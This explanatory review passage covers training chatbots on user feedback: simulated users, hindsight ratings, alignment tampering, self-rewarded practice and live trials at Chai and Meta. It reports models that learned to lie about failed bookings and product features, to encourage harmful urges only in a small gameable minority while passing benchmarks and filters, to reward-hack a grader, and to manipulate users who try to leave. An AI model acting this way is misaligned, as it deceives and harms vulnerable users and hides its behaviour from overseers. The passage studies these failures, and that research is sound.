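The starting model already flattered users' political views and sometimes gave bad advice, but otherwise it behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it was writing the harmful responses. Safety training might have prevented this, because KTO learns only from what the model happens to write, and the model might never have written a harmful response. Williams and colleagues think that small differences between harmless responses were enough to lead to the harmful ones. If the slightly more encouraging responses get better ratings, the next model starts out slightly more encouraging.

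In the booking setting, the model avoided admitting the error in three ways. It claimed that it had booked the ticket, asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is the most convincing of the four settings because the user doesn't have to be gullible. Anyone who can't see that the booking failed may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that reports success, long before they would discover the problem at the airport.

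The advice setting is the least convincing. Its simulated users always enjoy the harmful choice, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Most people would not give positive feedback to a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Only some of these users gave *gameable feedback*, meaning feedback that harmful or deceptive behaviour can make positive. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else suitable advice. The effect also appeared when the two groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

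Being a small minority doesn't protect these users, because the model can give a different response to each kind of prompt. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 90% of gameable users approve of encouragement and 30% of good advice, while for everyone else the figures are 10% and 80%:

| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone good advice | 79.0% |
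| Encourages only the gameable 2% | 80.2% |

The last policy earns the most approval, so training reinforces it. A company tracking its average approval would see a small improvement. If a smaller share of users were gameable, the model would have fewer examples to learn from, but the response that earns the most reward with those users would stay the same.

Standard tests also missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their models on public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy or their interests). The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Benchmark questions don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so a developer would have to test on conversations like those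 in training.

### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. The therapy model remained nearly as harmful even when these data made up as much as 75% of the total. Its benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the remedy was working.

The other was a filter: GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each conversation before training and removed those it considered harmful. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they trained on the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

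The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking about the weather. This is harder to catch because such a question is harmless in most conversations.

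The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason before answering, which it had not done during training. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It sometimes wrote openly about manipulating people for their own benefit, but written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

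The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't peculiar to Llama. But all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. Better safety training might make current models harder to corrupt, while a better understanding of people might make them quicker to spot susceptible users. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) also used simulated users who wanted validation, but one of its prompts tells the assistant the user's preference and asks for responses that satisfy it. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model had to learn through training what each kind of user would reward.

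The experiment also provides little evidence about long-term manipulation. In theory, longer horizons make it more rewarding to change users, but when Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much.

### Judging after the consequences

A lie about a booking earns a good rating because the user gives the rating before finding out what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested asking for the rating afterwards, which the paper calls *hindsight* feedback.

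Their main test was a shopping assistant. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products whose features only the assistant can see. The customer may also buy nothing. The customer's true benefit $U$ is

$$U=\begin{cases}0&\text{if the customer buys nothing,}\\-1&\text{if the product lacks the required feature,}\\ p_{\min}/p&\text{if the product has it,}\end{cases}$$

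where $p$ is the price paid and $p_{\min}$ is the price of the cheapest product with that feature. A customer who pays $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough gets 0.8.

One version of the assistant learned from ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings they gave after finding out whether the product met their requirement. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, played the customer and supplied the outcome. With Llama-2-7B as the assistant, and ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the results were:

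| Training method | When customers rated | Average rating | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | In hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | In hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought a product that lacked the feature they had asked for. Nearly all of them were delighted at the time, because the assistant had told them the product had it. PPO did more damage than DPO because it kept generating new responses and optimising them against the reward model, which gave it more opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

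Hindsight works because the assistant can influence what customers expect but not what the product turns out to be. The outcome can even be simulated, as long as the simulator doesn't see what the assistant said. When Liang and colleagues used the small assistant model to simulate outcomes, the true benefit under PPO was still 0.12. The small model's forecasts were less accurate, but the assistant gained nothing by lying.

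A study with 200 people then compared two assistants, both built with Llama-3-8B and DPO. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight. Once they learned whether the product met their requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second. These results strongly support training on hindsight, because real people confirmed what the simulated customers had suggested. They also show that a company comparing the two assistants on immediate ratings would have missed the difference.

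Buyers soon find out whether a television has 8K resolution, but the consequences of advice about drugs or a marriage can take years to appear, and by then the advice may have changed the person who judges it. Some mistakes can also go unnoticed in hindsight. In the study with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so an assistant that wrongly put them off a suitable television would not have been penalized, much as the booking model was not penalized when it talked users out of their trips.

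### When the raters are right and training still goes wrong

Hindsight helps people who have misjudged the help they received, but *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a problem that arises even when raters judge quality correctly. Suppose a model's better answers also contain something unwanted, such as advertising. Raters choose those answers, but their choices don't record why, so the reward model learns to favour the advertising as well as the quality.

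To test this, Hahm and colleagues planted such a link by training Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, to respond in one of two ways when a prompt contained the words "can you". About half of these answers were meant to be helpful and safe and to keep mentioning "AI", while the rest were meant to be unhelpful or harmful and not mention it. They then applied ordinary RLHF. For each of 5,120 prompts, the model wrote four answers, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a training pair.

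When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41.21% of the training pairs only the winner mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the loser did. The reward model trained on these pairs scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of pairs with similar content. After training with either PPO or DPO, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 0.194 to 1.00.

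GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for the training runs, but a survey by Hahm and colleagues confirmed that human raters would have produced similarly skewed data. They asked 20 people to pick the best and worst of four answers, which gave usable results for 993 prompts. Only the best answer mentioned AI in 36.05% of cases, and only the worst did in 1.31%.

The result depended on how strongly mentioning AI was linked to answer quality. In one test, the researchers generated several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. When the answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better than the others, picking from 16 answers instead of taking the first raised the share mentioning AI from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were about as good as the others, the share didn't rise. The same method amplified other planted habits, including brand promotion, sexist claims and statements about the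 model's own survival.

Fresh judgements might seem to be the cure. Hahm and colleagues retrained the reward model over five rounds. Each time they added comparisons of the best policy's latest answers, then trained the policy again from its starting point. The habit spread as before in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. But in the fifth round the quality of the answers also improved more slowly. The training pairs explain why:

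| Which answer mentioned AI | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 41.21% | 16.88% |
| Only the loser | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| Both | 3.12% | 64.52% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 18.56% |

The new judgements hardly ever counted against the word, because by then the policy used it in almost every answer. Most new pairs contained it on both sides, so they couldn't show whether people wanted it and only diluted the old evidence in its favour. Live collection could easily have the same weakness, since users can't choose an answer without the habit if the policy no longer offers one. A developer who suspects a particular habit could collect pairs of equally good answers with and without it. That doesn't help with habits nobody has thought of, and the detection method that Hahm and colleagues tried was wrong about more than half of the prompts it flagged.

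This kind of tampering doesn't require the model to have any aim of its own. The researchers created the link deliberately and made it very strong, because many of the answers without "AI" told users to do dangerous things. The KL penalty in the PPO runs was also tiny, with a coefficient of 0.001. The rise to 1.00 therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how far an ordinary model would drift. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links arise naturally in training.

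### What an assistant can gain from one judgement per task

Researchers can also use simulated users to measure the benefits of live feedback. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEAL, a test that gives an assistant a long series of related office or research tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet of customer numbers or checking a paper's claims against its code. Of the 4,200 tasks, 3,800 arrive one after another during use and 400 are held back for testing. The assistant attempts each live task once. The simulated user, Gemma4-31B, then marks the work against a hidden list of criteria and gives a single score and comment.

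With only one attempt, the assistant may never find out that a better approach existed. *Self-Rewarded Exploration* (SRE), the method that Tan and colleagues propose, lets it practise afterwards:

1. The system saves a copy of the files before the assistant starts work.
2. The assistant delivers its result, and the user gives a score and a comment.
3. A frozen copy of the original model turns the task, the attempt and the feedback into a list of marking criteria.
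4. The assistant tries the task seven more times in separate copies of the saved files, without seeing the feedback.
5. The frozen model marks each new attempt against the list, usually three times, and the system takes the middle score.
6. GRPO compares the seven attempts with each other and updates the assistant.

The comparison leaves out the user's own score because the frozen model gives higher scores than the user does. If the system mixed the two, a good live attempt could look worse than average merely because the user scored it more strictly. Raising the scores of all seven attempts by the same amount does no harm, since GRPO uses only the differences between them.

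Extra attempts help only if the frozen model that marks them can identify the good ones. In a sample of 100 research tasks, the seven attempts at each task had an average true score of 29.9 out of 100, and the best attempt at each task averaged 60.1. Picking the attempt that the model marked highest gave an average of 50.2 when its criteria drew on the user's feedback, and 44.1 when they came from the task description alone.

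The main experiments used Gemma4-E4B, a small model that people can run themselves. The gains below are in points out of 100 compared with an assistant that never learns, averaged over all the live tasks:

| Method | Research: gain during use | Research: unseen tasks | Office: gain during use | Office: unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 21.30 | 0 | 40.24 |
| Stored examples, fixed weights (CASCADE) | +2.49 | 24.93 | +0.92 | 45.59 |
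| Training on the single attempt (REINFORCE++) | +5.63 | 36.95 | −0.44 | 44.54 |
| SRE | +10.66 | 41.22 | +4.54 | 46.81 |

SRE did best in every column. Its advantage on research tasks was large and persisted in a second run with the tasks in a different order. On unseen office tasks it was only about a point ahead of CASCADE, which retrieves earlier successes and doesn't change the weights. SRE's scores on seven general tests, which included maths and science questions, didn't fall overall. SRE took 24 hours of computing for the research tasks, compared with 18 for single-attempt training. Doubling the number of updates for the single-attempt method raised its score on unseen research tasks only to 38.40, so the extra computing doesn't explain the whole difference.

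Much of the improvement came without user feedback. When Tan and colleagues withheld the feedback and let the frozen model write its criteria from the task description, SRE still scored 37.39 on unseen research tasks, slightly better than single-attempt training with all 1,800 user judgements. Adding the feedback raised the score by another 3.8 points, about a fifth of SRE's total gain over the original model. Practice and self-marking can apparently produce most of the improvement on tasks with clear instructions. The user's comment matters more when it contains something the instructions left out.

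### Missing and misleading feedback

Real users often give no feedback, or give wrong feedback. Tan and colleagues simulated these problems in shorter runs of 320 research tasks. They withheld half of the feedback, kept only the scores, or instructed the simulated user to write misleading comments. SRE improved on the original model's 21.30 in every case. On unseen tasks, it reached 29.10 with scores only and 28.95 with misleading comments on 80% of tasks.

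The assistant kept improving despite the misleading comments, mainly because it could learn from the task itself. SRE without any user feedback reached 28.23 in a run of the same length, and with accurate feedback it had reached 32.56 after 300 tasks, so the misleading comments removed most of the benefit of having a user.

The test was also easier than it sounds, because the numerical scores remained correct and only the comments were misleading. Users who give high scores to bad work, as the gameable users did in the therapy experiment, would be a harder test.

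DEAL also had a case of reward hacking. The simulated user originally gave partial credit for sensible text even if the file was broken, for example when the assistant saved plain text under a Word file's name. Policies trained with REINFORCE++ increasingly exploited this, and after 40 updates the reward collapsed. Training became stable after Tan and colleagues added an automatic check that gives zero reward to missing or invalid files. This weakness was specific to the simulation, since a person who couldn't open the document would have complained at once.

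Two practical limits remain. An assistant can redo a spreadsheet in a saved copy, but it can't unsend an email and try seven different versions to see which works best. Learning was also slow at first. The score on unseen research tasks hardly changed over the first 100 tasks and reached 34.55 after 500. A user who gave the assistant ten tasks a day and judged every one would need 50 working days to reach that score.

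### How closely simulated users resemble people

The most direct check is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It used τ-bench, a test in which a customer asks an AI agent for help with tasks such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer instead, and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

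The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. Only 1% of the messages from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and to quietly try a different approach when something went wrong, whereas people were more likely to complain. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

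Simulators also rated the experience more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than people did and answered more often that it would use the agent again. Its judgments of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly stricter than people's. A simulator's ratings can therefore be too high on one question and too low on another, so subtracting a fixed amount from them would not correct them.

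Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, ratings and the effect on the agent's success into an index from 0 to 100 of how closely simulated users match real ones. Comparing groups of people with each other gave 92.7, while the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the users' ratings in the advice setting of Williams and colleagues, scored 72.1. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, and four models built specifically for simulating users or human-like conversation did worse than the best general ones. In a small test on 50 tasks, telling a simulator about the differences the study had found made some of its habits more human but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

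Even the "true" result in a simulation depends on how someone defines success. τ-bench automatically checks whether the final database matches the expected one. Of the conversations that failed this check, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement arises because the check can't distinguish a completed request from one that the agent rightly refused. People also misjudge results sometimes, like the shoppers who were content until they learned what they had bought.

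How much the realism of simulated users matters depends on the claim. Williams and colleagues set out to show that training can find and exploit gameable feedback, which requires only that some real people react as their simulated users did. Their work can't show how many people would react that way, or how much harm a real product would cause. The gains in DEAL depend more on realism, because few people would mark every piece of work against a list of typically 10 to 16 criteria. Tan and colleagues themselves call the arrangement idealised.

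Zhou and colleagues recommend running broad comparisons with simulators, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to check whether the main conclusions hold. The shopping study did something similar, training on simulated customers and testing on people. But its participants were acting out a purchase, and the 451 people on τ-bench were playing customers with invented orders. Customers with a real problem, such as a cancelled flight, may be less patient than either group.

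## Live trials in chat products

A company with a chat product can test a new model on people who have real reasons for using the product. The company randomly gives some users the new model and others the old one, then compares what they do. Companies that train on live feedback use these A/B tests to decide which model to release, so the results also show how such training changes users' behaviour.

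### What random assignment establishes

Users are assigned to versions at random because, if they chose their own, the keenest might pick the new one and make it look better than it is. Holidays, news and rival products then affect both groups alike, so any difference too large to be chance comes from the version itself, as Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft explain in *Novelty and Primacy*.

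The test doesn't show why behaviour changed, though. When Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with a button for its Mail app, clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The increase in button clicks then shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people were clicking out of confusion, because they expected the old button. In another test, a bug showed users a blank page, and page views rose sharply because people kept reloading it.

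A *novelty effect* is one that fades as people get used to a change. Other effects grow as people learn to use something new. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who agreed that short and long trials rarely show effects in opposite directions. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

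The early effect of a change on usage can reverse when the change affects the quality of what people see. Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. At YouTube, demoting "trashy" videos cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in the comparison group.

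The number of daily users is especially slow to respond. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only about 15% of it is visible on day seven. Short trials also overrepresent frequent users and exclude people who don't open the app that week.

Live learning can also distort an A/B test when both versions keep learning from the same pool of feedback, a problem Si (2023) analyses in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*. Suppose a new chatbot version tells more jokes. The old version learns from reactions to those jokes and may start joking too. The difference between the groups then no longer shows what would happen if everyone got the new version.

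Si avoids this problem by training each version on weighted data. A classifier estimates the probability that each data point came from the new version's group. If the groups are equal in size and that probability is 80%, the data point gets a weight of $0.8/0.5=1.6$ in training the new version and $0.2/0.5=0.4$ in training the old one. Freezing both versions during the trial also avoids the problem, but the trial then tests two checkpoints rather than the learning process.

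### Chai's early trials

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on signs of interest from users' ordinary use of the app. One reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking after a response, and another predicted whether the user would accept the response without asking for a new one. The chatbot wrote four responses each time, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score, without changing the chatbot's weights.

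This selection made conversations up to 70% longer. More training data helped: the gain rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, reaching about 50% with 24 million. Irvine and colleagues then gave groups of new users different reward models and followed them for 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
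| The user doesn't ask for another response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All figures are relative to a chatbot without a reward model. The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the worst retention of the three. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is fairly convincing, but the gap between the last two could be chance. A company that only wanted to keep its users would have chosen the wrong model if it had measured only conversation length.

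### Training on hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can hold a finger on a response and react with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts as a reward. They chose hearts because people who gave them were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot, and the link was stronger than for thumbs-up. That analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to keep using it.

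Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart. Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million examples, 10% of which had one. Their reward model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, took up to ten turns of conversation as input and predicted whether the response would get a heart.

Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% changes the odds from 1 in 999 to 1 in 9, a factor of 111. If a response's true chance of a heart is $p$, a perfectly trained reward model therefore gives it the score

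$$q=\frac{111p}{1+110p}.$$

A true chance of 0.1% becomes a score of 10%, 0.2% becomes 18%, and 1% becomes 53%. Responses stay in the same order, but average scores can mislead. A model whose responses all have a 0.2% chance of a heart averages 18.2%. A model with a 0.4% chance on half its responses and no chance on the rest gets just as many hearts, but averages only 15.4%. The scores can help rank models, but they don't predict the reaction rate unless someone converts them back.

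The ranking worked well in practice. Han and colleagues scored the responses of ten earlier models to the same 10,000 prompts and compared each model's average score with the change in hearts in its live trial. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.8, which would still be high. But none of the ten had trained directly on hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score withstands reward hacking.

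### The three-arm trial

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from expert annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. Only the weight on hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
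| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Per million responses, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The aggressive version's gain is solid, but the moderate version's is less certain than it appears, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though the same person sends many of them. If this dependence raised the variance by just 17%, the moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant.

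Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, which means the baseline's response would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. The other version's gap of 0.07 points corresponds to a win rate of about 52% for the baseline. Safety also got slightly worse in both versions trained on hearts. One likely reason is that people seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model scores refusals low. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped.

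The most visible change was in tone, as responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### Why saying goodbye paid

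The aggressive version also learned to end conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!". When a user typed gibberish twice in a row, it said goodbye both times. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation that went well. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Users were responding to the conversation, but the reward model could predict hearts more accurately by scoring farewells highly, and the policy could then produce farewells even when the conversation had not gone well.

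Goodbyes can also raise the number of hearts per response by shortening conversations. Suppose conversations last ten responses and one conversation in a hundred gets a heart, so 0.1% of responses get one. If the model ends conversations after eight responses and people give the same number of hearts, the rate rises to 0.125%, a 25% increase. The trial's main result was measured in hearts per response, so this effect could explain part of the gain.

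Han and colleagues tested several weights to limit the model's habit of saying goodbye, and chose the moderate one. That version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, but they didn't see it repeat itself. They suggest that a later system could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A pointless goodbye would then earn no reward, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough heart score makes up for a useless response.

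### CharacterFlywheel

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind these characters, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. After that, a new version followed every three to six weeks, each trained partly on conversations with earlier ones.

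Nie and colleagues give inconsistent dates for the work. In the abstract, the deployments run from July 2024 to April 2025. In the introduction, the 15 versions span January 2024 to September 2025, but in the results section the period ends in April 2025. The listed release dates run from March 2024 to March 2025, so September is probably a mistake.

For each new version, they typically gave 10% of users the new model and 10% the current one for seven days. *Engagement breadth* is how regularly the average user was active during the week. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of activity among people who were active at all. The table gives the change in both, and also how often a reward model preferred the new version's responses to the old one's, on conversations with the public and on internal ones:

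| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, public | Reward-model win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

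Six of the eight models beat the baseline on both breadth and depth, although Nie and colleagues report that seven did. Seven models beat it on each measure separately, but version 8 fell short on breadth and version 12 on depth. Four of the six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains on both measures. The best breadth and the best depth came from different models.

Depth is averaged only over active users, so it can rise when light users leave, even if nobody sends more messages. Suppose 50 users send ten messages each and another 50 send two, an average of six. If half of the light users stop using the product, the average among the remaining users rises by 22%. This probably doesn't explain the three largest gains in depth, because those models also increased breadth.

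Some of the gains came from image generation rather than feedback. Version 9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, as much as the version's whole gain. Version 10 began to send images without being asked. Some other abilities declined. For example, the score on MBPP, a set of programming problems, fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14.

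### Why annotators remained the main judges

Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses and picked the more engaging one. The team had millions of users, but user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. With annotators, the team could choose which conversations to compare. They could also discard pairs that differed too much in length or emoji use, so that the reward model didn't simply learn to prefer long or emoji-filled responses.

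The team tried five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down and written feedback. It used none of them as a direct reward in the final method. Only continuing and thumbs up survived, as extra scores for choosing which responses the model should learn to imitate. Nie and colleagues found four problems with training on such signals directly:

- People skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a useful clarifying question and press it on the final answer, so a reward model learns to prefer long answers to questions.
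- They often press it at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes. That rewards flattery, the fault behind the withdrawn ChatGPT update.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict reactions by recognising the use instead of judging the response.
- A reaction may reflect how the user felt about earlier turns.

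The second problem produced Meta's goodbyes. The third may also have inflated the heart reward model's measured accuracy. The model scored responses with a heart above those without one 85% of the time, but these responses came from different conversations, and some kinds of conversation attract far more hearts than others.

Annotators' judgements were noisy too. When three annotators judged each pair, reward models matched one annotator's verdict, chosen at random, only about 60% of the time, and matched unanimous verdicts 71% to 73% of the time. The judgements also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 60.8% of that month's choices in live chats with annotators, but only 50.0% of November's, no better than chance. A reward model also trained on the newer comparisons predicted 62.8% of November's choices.

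Nie and colleagues directly tested whether more recent prompts improve training. They trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The first achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The trial randomly assigned real users, so it is better evidence for keeping training data close to the current model than most of the simulated comparisons. However, a reward model supplied the scores in both cases, so the result applies only to the choice of conversations used for training.

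### The version that failed

Before release, version 12 looked like the best model so far. The reward model rated its responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on public conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones, which was a warning sign. In the live trial, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

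They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a sign of overfitting. They also distrust wins that are too big, and aim to stay below 65%, ideally near 60%. They say that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but by their own figures version 14 won 68.1% on public conversations, and it had the largest gain in breadth of all. Version 11 had also exceeded the limit and done well. The gap between the win rates separates the failure from the successes much better, though there is only one failure to judge by. The gap was 27 points for version 12, which failed, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11.

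To catch superficial habits, the team also keeps test conversations separate from training data, compares the results of two kinds of reward model, and tracks features such as length, stock phrases and emojis after each stage of training. Fixing the reward model isn't always enough. In one experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so they had to clean the prompts as well.

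### Is engagement worth maximising?

Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot exists to entertain, and that people who find it captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. On this view, users' behavior is a more direct measure of the chatbot's success than the opinions of paid raters. Han and colleagues add that raters follow written guidelines, which may not match what users care about. These arguments are reasonable, since people know whether they enjoy a conversation and can close the app if they don't.

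In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. People who used it on more days or for more minutes were functioning better four weeks later, adjusting for how well they were functioning at the start. Days and minutes each explained only about 0.6% to 2.2% of the remaining variation, and the number of messages did not explain a significant amount. The study did not randomly assign people to use Ash more, so those who were already recovering may have kept using it.

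A randomised trial gives better evidence, which is less favourable to engagement. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults chatted with a Llama model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it warm and personal for some people and formal for others. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

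Attachment, however, grew over the month. People with a warm version were sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points, and this gap widened as the trial went on. They were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Yet they didn't find the model more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a formal one, one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. They didn't find that warmth harmed people's health on average. A seven-day trial would have measured the warm versions near the peak of their appeal, and a later rise in use could have reflected attachment rather than enjoyment.

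People may also stay in a conversation they are trying to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye to chatbots 200 times on each of six companion apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies tried to hold the user back with guilt, curiosity or pressure. The rate on Chai, one of the five, was 13.5%. No replies on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used these tactics. The audit can't show whether the tactics came from training on engagement or from the developers' instructions.

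De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. After an ordinary farewell from the chatbot, people sent 0.23 more messages on average. They sent 3.6 when it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. Curiosity explained much of this increase, and anger explained some of the extra messages after other tactics, but enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go. A reward model that predicts whether the user continues would count all these replies as successes. Training on hearts made Meta's model say goodbye too often, while training on this signal could make a model always try to keep users from leaving. That could also hurt the company, since the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app in a further experiment.

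In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who kept up more intensive, companionship-focused or self-revealing use reported slightly lower wellbeing later on. The associations were very small, and without random assignment they may reflect other differences between the users.

Among measures of engagement, returning after a month is therefore better evidence of satisfaction than sending another message, as both Chai's retention figures and the study of Ash suggest. But people can also return because they are attached to the chatbot. To distinguish attachment from satisfaction, a company would have to run a long trial and ask people in both groups how they are doing, as Kirk and colleagues did. Chai's and Meta's published trials compared only how people reacted, how much they chatted and whether they returned.

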